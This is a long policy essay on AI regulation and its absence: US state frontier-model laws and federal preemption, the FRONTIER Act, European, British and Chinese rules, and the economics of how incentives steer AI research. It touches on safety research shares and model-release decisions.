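The fight since then has centred on three state laws. All three cover the companies that train the largest models, and none requires a company to ask permission before releasing one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade news site The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent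 audits, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws are modest, which helped them pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while those that mirror what companies already do became law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53. The veto of SB 1047 is one of the clearest cases in American politics of a decision not to regulate AI, because a single official rejected a finished bill and published his reasons.

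### Why blocking a state law is an action

If Congress does nothing in 2027, a large AI developer will still have to publish its safety plans and report its accidents to at least three states. If Congress instead forbids states to impose such duties, the developer can stop immediately. Such a ban would require a bill, a majority in each chamber and the president's signature.

This holds even if one rejects Robert Hale's argument that property and contract law make every market partly a product of government. The baseline here is a set of recent statutes that name the AI industry, and preemption would make them unenforceable.

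Supporters of preemption reply that the dispute is over who should regulate AI, not whether anyone should. A company can hardly build separate models for New York and Ohio, so New York's rules tend to reach Ohio, whose residents can't vote in New York. S&P Global cites the Evans-Langworthy letter, which describes New York as a "de facto national regulator" under the RAISE Act. The complaint is fair, and it is a good reason to pass a federal law that does the same job, but a poor reason to ban state rules without replacing them, which would leave people in both states without those rules.

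The industry also argues that preemption would save the federal government money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated the savings at about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that CCIA assumed the adoption figures itself.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

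After Congress had twice refused to preempt state AI laws, Trump tried to discourage them by executive order on December 11, 2025. His main reason was that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a race with adversaries. He also argued that fifty sets of rules would be hard on start-ups, that some state laws forced "ideological bias" into models, and that some reached beyond state borders.

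An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump used the tools that a president does control:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to part of the money in a $42.45 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allows.
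- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's not passing such laws, or on its promising not to enforce them while the grant lasts.
- Two federal commissions had to look for ways to override state laws with federal standards on disclosure and deception.

The order's exemptions for child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The order does not exempt child safety laws from the task force or the funding conditions.

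The legal basis for the broadband condition is uncertain. Congress created the programme to connect homes to the internet. As the legal publication Lawfare reconstructs it, the administration's implicit theory is that officials may consider a state's AI policy when they judge whether its spending plan is in the public interest.

Much of the plan also depended on the Commerce Department's list. The penalty on broadband money applies to states that the list identifies, and the deadline for one of the two commissions starts only when the list is published. The list was due by March 11, 2026, but in May a newsletter from Jenner & Block, the law firm that published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), noted that the department had still not published it. Federal inaction had therefore delayed part of an order against state regulation, and outsiders cannot classify that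 inaction without knowing why the department was late.

In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit to block a Colorado law that would make developers and users of AI guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed the suit on April 9. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It needed a constitutional argument because Congress has passed no AI statute that could override Colorado's. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on a request to suspend it. The law was due to take effect on June 30, so xAI won this reprieve before it had to comply, and without a vote in any legislature.

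### The White House's advice to Congress

Trump's order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on March 20, 2026. The proposal asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, from penalizing developers for what third parties do with their models, and from burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States could keep their general laws, their zoning powers over data centres and their rules for their own use of AI.

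The White House AI framework makes a little over 30 recommendations, many of which concern what Congress should not do (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). For example, Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". On the threat of AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks, the framework has only one recommendation, that the relevant agencies should understand frontier models and plan for the dangers. Kraus finds nothing on AI in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

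The White House's recommendation on copyright is a clear case of calculated inaction. Officials believe that training AI on copyrighted work is legal, but they acknowledge that others disagree. They urge Congress to let the courts decide, watch what happens and then consider whether more is needed. Kraus suspects that they expect AI developers to fare better in court than under any bill that could pass, though the White House did not give this as a reason for waiting.

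Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that Congress would have great difficulty passing even this short list, although Republicans controlled both chambers, because the disagreements cut across party lines and repeat older fights over technology that Congress has never settled. Sen. Blackburn had released her own plan two days before the White House published its plan. She also wanted one national rulebook, but she rejected what her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "AI amnesty". Her draft would end Section 230, give chatbot developers a duty of care to users and keep minors from using AI companions.

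### Audits in exchange for preemption

On June 4, 2026, two days after news of Trump's order on voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt at a bargain. They published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would put new federal duties on developers and suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development.

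The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes substantive duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish safety plans and hire a federally licensed auditor to check whether they followed their plans and whether the plans were good enough. They would have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at immediate risk, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

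In return, the draft would override some state AI laws. Trahan's office listed among them a California law that makes companies summarize their training data, and it described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that a floor set by the states would become "a federal ceiling".

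The three-year limit may have reassured fewer people than intended because Congress had extended a three-year ban before. In 1998 it banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

Groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal framework so far but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. The commentary said the draft would be "an excellent first step" if it had narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

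On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the safety parts of the draft and sorts companies by size. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new one. Those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million must publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Companies with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must give a licensed outside body continuing access to judge whether their models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk. The official who runs the system could raise these thresholds as technology changes, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives no power to lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing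 power.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power over AI that no American official now has by statute. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require new findings. If the company asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the order there.

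Preemption shrank to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits, and incident reporting. But these are the core of the state laws on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the changes but still opposed the preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also complained that employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

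On November 19, after Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. That would meet Carson's objection about the ceiling, but industry would not get much of what it wanted from a federal law, since companies would still face different rules in different states. As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full text.

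### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union passed a comprehensive AI Act in 2024 and then postponed part of it. The strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, after dozens of European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause, a European Commission spokesman said there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay, and the new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

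The Commission said it delayed the rules because European standards bodies had fallen behind on the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Firms cannot easily follow rules whose details don't exist yet, so the delay was partly reluctant. It was also calculated, because the Commission presented it as part of a drive to cut costs for European business, and it could have kept the dates and enforced the rules lightly at first. The EU postponed rules for employers and banks but kept its rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful of these models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

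A second European retreat was officially due to deadlock, a reason governments rarely give for abandoning a proposal. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the lawmakers who would have to pass it. Critics suspected that the Commission had also lost interest.

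Britain still has no binding law on the most powerful AI models, although its government has had the votes to pass one since 2024. In its manifesto that year, the Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" developing these models, and it then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, mentioned the idea but didn't list a bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. That June it reported a further delay so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

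A government with that majority can pass almost any bill it cares about. The House of Lords fought ministers over AI and copyright in 2025, and a bill takes up time that ministers may want for something else, but neither obstacle could have stopped a determined government for two years. The most likely explanation is calculated inaction, and the motive changed over time. The previous Conservative government had been more open about its motive than Labour. In a 2023 policy paper, it decided against new legislation, arguing that rigid rules could hold back innovation, and asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles instead.

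China regulates chatbots more tightly than the US federal government does, though American opponents of regulation sometimes cite China as the rival the United States is racing against. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draws a sample of 1,000, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The first risks listed are political, such as inciting people to subvert state power.

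The final version of these rules expressly exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Officials added the exemption after public comment on a draft published a few months earlier, so it was a choice. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train and run a dangerous model internally without triggering these particular duties, which is the situation that the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act try to address. It is harder to say why China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

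### Where deadlock explains more than choice

The table classifies the main episodes using McConnell and 't Hart's types. Some episodes are actions that produced or prolonged an absence of rules, and for those the type describes why the rules were absent.

| Episode | Closest type | Main evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office guidance, 2020 | Calculated | Agencies had to weigh costs and benefits before adding a rule |
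| Revocation of Biden's order, 2025 | Ideological | Trump rejected the policy as an attack on the industry and ordered no replacement for the reporting duty |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, 2024 | Calculated | Newsom gave specific objections and later signed a narrower law |
| No federal frontier law, 2025–26 | Mostly imposed | Rival drafts, with opponents in both parties |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | Reluctant and calculated | Late standards, and a campaign to cut business costs |
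| EU liability directive | Imposed | The Commission saw no prospect of agreement |
| Britain's deferred bill | Calculated | A large majority and changing reasons for delay |
| China's exemption for non-public AI | Calculated | Officials added it between draft and final text |

The lack of a US federal law on frontier AI matters most, because most of the leading developers are American. It is also the hardest case to describe as a choice, because by mid-2026 nearly everyone involved wanted some federal AI law. The White House wanted a light law that preempted state laws, Blackburn wanted a strict one for chatbots, and Obernolte and Trahan wanted audits in exchange for preemption. Safety groups wanted the audits without the preemption. Many of these parties preferred no law to one they disliked, so none passed.

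Choices still contributed to that deadlock. The White House advised Congress against creating a regulator, and House and Senate leaders decided which bills got time. If the Republican majority had badly wanted audits, it could have required them without preempting state law, and would probably have found Democratic votes. But particular people made these choices, and "the United States chose not to regulate AI" overstates them, especially since three large states have regulated it.

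Deadlock in Congress also affects AI companies differently from the employers in Jacob Hacker's study. Federal law already shielded those employers from state rules, but AI companies have no such protection. States can keep legislating as long as Congress does nothing, so the companies need Congress to act. This helps explain why opponents of AI regulation have spent so much effort since 2025 trying to pass a federal law.

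Responsibility for not regulating AI will be easier to assign in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold both chambers. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Most bills will still need some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and Trump can veto any that reach him. Trump will be responsible if he vetoes an audit bill, and Democratic leaders will be responsible if they never bring one to a vote.

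## Who decides what kind of AI gets built when government does not?

American safety laws and bills on frontier models leave companies free to build either software that replaces call-centre workers or software that helps them. Economists call this choice the direction of technology, as distinct from its speed. When no government makes the choice, companies do, mostly based on expected profit. That profit depends partly on taxes, patents and privacy laws that governments adopted for other reasons.

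### How companies choose what to work on

The drug industry offers some of the clearest evidence on how market size affects innovation, because diseases and new drugs are both easy to count. In *Distorted Innovation*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reviews his study with Joshua Linn about the baby boom generation. As that generation aged, demand grew first for drugs taken by younger and middle-aged people, then for drugs taken by older people. A 1% larger market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

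Companies also care about how long they can keep rivals from copying their products. American patents last for a fixed term, and drug companies usually apply before they test a drug on patients. A trial of a late-stage cancer drug can finish quickly because differences in survival soon appear, but a trial of a preventive drug may last for much of the patent term. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that this strongly favours research on late-stage treatments over prevention, although nobody designed patent law to do so.

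AI companies rely heavily on secrecy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Companies can profit more easily from a training method they keep secret than from a safety technique that outsiders must see in order to check.

Legal requirements also affect which AI systems get built. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organizations abandon AI systems or never start them, cites evidence that record-keeping duties can discourage developers from building systems that store protected personal data. Some companies avoid building in places with strict rules.

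Companies tend to keep building what their staff already know how to build. A laboratory with hundreds of engineers who train language models can improve one more cheaply than it can start on something else. Prestige may have a similar effect. Acemoglu suspects that many AI researchers most admire systems that match people at a task, which would lead them to favour automation over tools that help people work. He presents this as a possibility for others to study, and the effect of prestige is much harder to measure than market size.

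### Private and social returns

The theory of how incentives shape invention goes by the name of directed technical change. John Hicks gave an early version in 1932, arguing that when labour or another input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In Acemoglu's model, a fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies and go where their inventions will earn more. A company therefore picks path A over path B when

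R(A) > R(B)

In the model, the private return R is η × Nᵟ × π, where η is how productive research on that path is, N is the knowledge that earlier researchers have built up there, and π is the profit from an invention. The exponent δ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones, and when it is zero they don't help at all.

In simplified form, society does better with A only when

R(A) + E(A) > R(B) + E(B)

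E stands for externalities, the costs and benefits to people outside a transaction that its price does not reflect. Because the first condition does not include E, a company can judge its own interests correctly and still choose the worse path.

High prices can also distort the choice of technology. Acemoglu estimates that companies selling cures and late treatments charge 170% above cost on average, against 46% for companies in preventive medicine. He calculates that the best ratio of curative to preventive technology would be less than half the ratio the market produces.

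For automation he used patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Workers who lose their jobs typically earn about 15% less afterwards, which suggests that the old job was worth more to them than their time cost society. A company that automates the job saves the whole wage, including the part that is simply the worker's loss. Acemoglu converts this into a harm, τ, of 0.07 on the model's scale. If markups are equal, the best ratio of automation to other technology, divided by the market's ratio, is

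(1 − τ)^(σ / (1 − δσ)) = 0.93^2.8 ≈ 0.82

The symbol σ measures how easily producers can substitute one technology's inputs for the other's. Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23. The best ratio is therefore 18% below the market's, although the harm is 7%. The gap is bigger than the harm because scientists respond strongly to profit and each discovery makes the next one on the same path easier.

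This distortion has a modest cost, about 1% of consumption. If only half of workers lose anything beyond the value of their time, the ratio should be 9% lower and the cost falls to 0.2%. Acemoglu calls his results suggestive, and his data end well before ChatGPT's release.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can build A, an agent that replaces call-centre staff, or B, an assistant that helps them with difficult calls. A would earn the company $10 million a year and harm other people by $4 million. B would earn it $9 million and benefit other people by $2 million. The company picks A because it earns more, although A is worth $6 million a year to society as a whole and B is worth $11 million.

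A subsidy of just above 1 for B, or a tax of just above 1 on A, would reverse the choice. The government doesn't have to pay the whole social difference of 5, because it only needs to close the gap in profit.

Now suppose that the company starts on A, and that each year of experience raises A's profit by 1 while B stays the same.

| Years spent on A | Profit from A | Social value of A | Profit from B | Social value of B | Subsidy to B must exceed |
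|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 6 |

After five years, A is no worse for society than B, so a subsidy large enough to make the company switch would bring society no benefit that year. But B hasn't improved only because nobody worked on it. If the company had started on B and learned at the same rate, B would now be worth 16. Someone who first looked at the industry at this point might overlook this and conclude that the market had chosen well.

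### Fuel prices and car patents

The car industry provides evidence that policy can change the direction of technology. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied patents by 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

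Fuel prices differ between countries largely because fuel taxes differ, and car makers sell in different countries. The researchers calculated a fuel price for each company based on where it had taken out patents before 1986. If a company had 20 earlier patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American price changes counted twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. This let the researchers compare companies that faced different price changes in the same year, so a worldwide trend towards electric cars could not explain the result.

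A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with a 10% larger existing stock of dirty patents later produced 5% to 6% more dirty patents, but only about 1.4% more clean ones.

Aghion and colleagues used these estimates to simulate the years after 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the world's stock of clean car patents did not catch up with the dirty stock until well after 2030. It caught up in 2020 with a permanent 40% rise in fuel prices, but still only after 2030 with a 10% rise. The 40% rise achieved much less when they removed the effect of past patents from the simulation. So experience can lock an industry into a bad path, as in the call-centre example, but it also strengthens a policy that starts companies on a better one.

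The study is good evidence that prices can steer invention, but it doesn't show that every policy can. Public spending on clean transport research had no significant effect on either kind of patent, which surprised the researchers. Emission rules had no significant effect either. Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to tax, because a litre of petrol releases about the same amount whoever burns it.

### Did privacy law change the direction of AI?

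The nearest equivalent for AI is research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union has enforced since 2018. Legislators wanted to protect personal data, but they also unintentionally made some kinds of AI more expensive to develop.

Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the inventions needed. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more patents on methods that save data and fewer on methods that use a lot of it. Companies based in the EU accounted for most of the change. The law also seems to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened established companies. It may therefore have moved research in a direction that people who value privacy would prefer, while leaving fewer companies to decide that direction.

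Other studies disagree about how large the effects were. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, studied the amount of AI innovation, not its direction. The Bay Area Council, a business group, summarizes their main result in *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation* as 10.8% fewer AI patents in countries under the GDPR, relative to the earlier gap between those countries and others.

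By contrast, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis at Lund University, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant effect on the number of AI patents and no significant shift towards data-saving methods. A comparison of only five countries could easily miss a moderate effect, and national totals hide the difference between companies that sell a lot in Europe and those that don't. The evidence still favours some change in direction, but much less firmly than the evidence on cars.

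### How much AI research is about safety?

A company that funds safety research often gets only part of the benefit. If it learns how to detect deception in a model, for example, its rivals and the public benefit too. Companies are therefore likely to do too little of this research.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (excluding NeurIPS 2026), and averaged 4.2% over all years. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) describes an older count from Georgetown University, which put the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. That count used a different definition and a much larger pool of papers.

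Most of this growth happened before any binding law on frontier models took effect, which suggests that researchers do not wait for a government order to study safety. Specialist charities and institutes did not pay for most of it either. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could check, 804 had no detectable link to the safety organizations and funders on their list.

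The papers' subjects are less reassuring. The two largest over the whole period were interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Alignment training teaches a model to do what its users want, which also makes it easier to sell. Only nine papers were about control, or limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its operators. This pattern fits the theory that profit guides research, but it could also arise because control is a young field and much safety work appears in reports and blog posts that are never submitted to a conference.

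Conference papers also reveal little about priorities inside the leading companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, although Anthropic may just have started to publicize its products more. The count gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's research, and it doesn't measure how much money, staff or computing power each company devotes to safety.

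### Who decides whether to release a model?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). California law requires OpenAI to follow a safety plan, but the company writes that plan itself, and no American official could have ordered it to hold the model back if it had judged the test results differently.

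Companies also decide whether to keep a model for themselves. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Withholding a model might protect the public from misuse, but it would also give the company a research tool no one else has. A rule that covers only products on sale would not affect that choice.

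Outsiders often lack the information to judge these decisions. Stanford HAI finds that developers of frontier models rarely publish the results of tests for responsible behaviour, and that transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may well have been right, but the public had to rely mainly on the company's own account.

### Can a government know which path is better?

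In the call-centre example, the government knows that A does 4 of harm and B does 2 of good, but real governments don't have such figures. In *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* (2026), the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, bases its case against steering AI on this lack of information.

The essay begins with Theodore Maiman, the inventor of the laser, who told the New York Times in 1964 that "a laser is a solution seeking a problem." Lasers now read bar codes, carry telephone calls and cut tissue in surgery. Percy Spencer got the idea for the microwave oven when a chocolate bar melted near the radar equipment he was working on. If inventors cannot predict how their inventions will be used, officials are unlikely to do better.

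The essay applies this to "so-so technologies", a term from Acemoglu's work for technologies that replace workers but raise productivity too little to create new jobs elsewhere. Self-checkout is the usual example. Customers do the cashier's work, but the shop doesn't save enough to expand, cut prices or pay its remaining staff more. If officials could identify such technologies, they might have good reason to discourage them.

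To do that, the essay argues, officials would have to answer some hard questions. They would need to know whether people will use a product to help workers or to replace them, and often the same product can do both. A marketing employee might ask an AI tool to check a brochure for typos or to write the whole brochure. Officials would also have to predict how much more productive the buyer will become, whether that gain will create jobs at the buyer, its suppliers or its customers, and which later inventions depend on the product.

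The last question is the hardest. Suppose work on the call-centre agent eventually leads to a medical triage system worth 8 to society. A would then be worth 14 in total and B only 11, so the subsidy that moved the company to B would have left society worse off by 3.

The essay uses telephone exchanges as its historical case. When AT&T introduced mechanical switching, it replaced operators, who had one of the most common jobs for American women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that many of these women were less likely to be working years later, and that those who found new jobs tended to earn less. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards found other work without a significant fall in wages. Protecting the operators might have delayed the digital exchanges that came later. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should help displaced workers and not interfere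 with the technology.

It also warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. AI companies know far more about their models than officials do. If the goal is as vague as "good" AI, large companies can persuade regulators to define it in ways that keep out smaller rivals.

Nuclear power is a better example than lasers, because regulators did narrow the choice of reactor designs. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes dozens of designs under study in the 1950s. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules developed around those designs. Light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis see a similar risk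 in limiting the size of AI models, since larger models may be easier to align. They also note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, over 100 pages long, did not mention large language models.

### Steering without meaning to

The main reply to the knowledge objection is that governments steer technology whether or not they try. The Economic Innovation Group accepts that grants and research subsidies have shaped innovation, including the early internet and mRNA vaccines, but says this isn't steering because officials who award grants don't ask how a technology will affect demand for labour. But a grant affects what researchers work on whether or not officials ask that question. Government purchases can do the same by giving one design a guaranteed customer.

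Taxes also affect what kind of AI gets built. An American employer who pays a clerk $50,000 a year owes $3,825 in federal payroll tax, but owes no payroll tax on software that does the same work. Congress introduced the tax to pay for pensions and later health care, but it also makes replacing the clerk with software slightly more attractive.

This reply shows that neutrality is hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that deliberate steering would work. The essay's defenders could argue that many small, accidental biases do less damage than one confident plan, and the history of nuclear power supports them. Even so, a government needs less knowledge to remove a bias it created than to identify the best technology. For example, it could tax labour and software more evenly without taking a view on call centres.

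Acemoglu also tries to avoid the need for foresight. He agrees that companies are better than officials at finding promising inventions, and he limits his case to distortions that researchers can measure. A fuel tax, for example, makes pollution expensive but lets car makers choose between batteries and hydrogen. This approach works where the harm is known. For automation, Acemoglu's estimate of the cost to society changes fivefold depending on one assumption about workers' losses, so the objection that officials lack the necessary knowledge remains strong. It is weaker for harms such as fraud or cyberattacks, because officials can know that victims lose money without predicting the labour market.

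Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms, and would leave most other harms to liability after the event. They also prefer rules that set a goal and let companies find the method. This approach seems right for the choice between products, where the Economic Innovation Group's argument is strongest. It is less convincing for disasters whose damage no company could pay for, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that would be bankrupt anyway.

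### Is this really delegation to markets?

People who call non-regulation a choice often say that government has delegated decisions about AI to the market. That describes applications fairly well, since thousands of firms decide whether to build a tutor, a legal assistant or a companion on someone else's model, and customers decide which products survive.

A small number of organizations increasingly control frontier models, according to Stanford HAI. Their executives decide what application builders have to work with. An executive who refuses to publish a model's weights, or has it trained mainly to write code, affects thousands of products at once.

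Competition still limits these executives but does not reliably make them more responsible. Bryan and Teodoridis discuss work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on companies that care about both profit and ethics. Fierce competition makes it harder to sell a product that is safer but otherwise slightly worse. It also lowers profits, so a company gives up less by acting ethically. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be stronger in AI, so breaking up the leading companies would not necessarily lead to better choices.

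A comparison with China suggests that ownership may matter less than critics expect. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that a small set of large private firms dominates American AI patenting, while private firms, universities and state-owned enterprises share it in China. Yet the two countries have followed similar paths across the fields of AI. This evidence is weak because Chinese inventors draw heavily on American work and broad fields can hide important differences. For example, two countries may patent equally often in computer vision while one uses it for medical scans and the other for surveillance.

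The word "delegation" is also misleading, because it implies that a government held a power and handed it over. The word fits Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which left developers to decide whether to build in a way to shut down their models. It fits Congress less well, because companies were choosing what software to write long before any member proposed an AI law. In most cases, it is more accurate to say governments have left frontier models to a few companies and applications to the market.

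## When is it reasonable for a government to wait?

Leaving a technology to the companies that make it can be the right decision. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for this approach, which he calls "permissionless innovation". In *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he defines it as the idea that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". Under this principle, anyone who wants to stop an invention must make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and governments can deal with other problems if they appear.

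Thierer believes that innovation improves human well-being more than anything else in the long run, and that people learn mainly by trial and error. A regulator who bans something because of a worst-case scenario also prevents the trials that would have tested whether the fear was justified. Thierer would still have courts punish fraud and officials negotiate codes of conduct with companies, as the Obama administration did for drones and driverless cars.

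The main alternative to this view is the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids a risky activity until its supporters prove it safe. No company could prove that a chatbot is safe. Strict precaution also does not account for the harm a ban can do. The Cato Institute gives the example of rules that slow life-saving self-driving cars.

Thierer makes an exception for serious harm, so his disagreement with people who fear frontier models is largely about evidence. He admits that there is no widely shared definition of technological harm. Trial and error works well when the damage is limited and somebody usually notices it, as with a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but it works badly when the first error could be a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that hardly anyone, however much they favor markets, would let private individuals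 buy nuclear weapons.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can change the course of a new technology cheaply but doesn't know what will go wrong, and by the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Cities had come to depend on cars by the time people worried about carbon dioxide from exhausts.

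It can be hard to know early on what an AI system can do, and hard to reverse its adoption or release later. Winter and Bullock note that even the people who create a model may not know at first what it can do. A hospital that has reorganized its staff around an AI system can't easily give it up, and a company that has published a model's weights can't get them back.

The dilemma is as much a warning against waiting too long as it is the reason to wait that people often cite. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. American policy on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, came close to this. The technique first caused alarm in the 1970s, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin*. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health imposed strict safety guidelines on the research it funded, and from 1978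 it relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared. However, an agency can revise the conditions on its own grants much more easily than Congress can revise a statute.

### What a year's delay is worth

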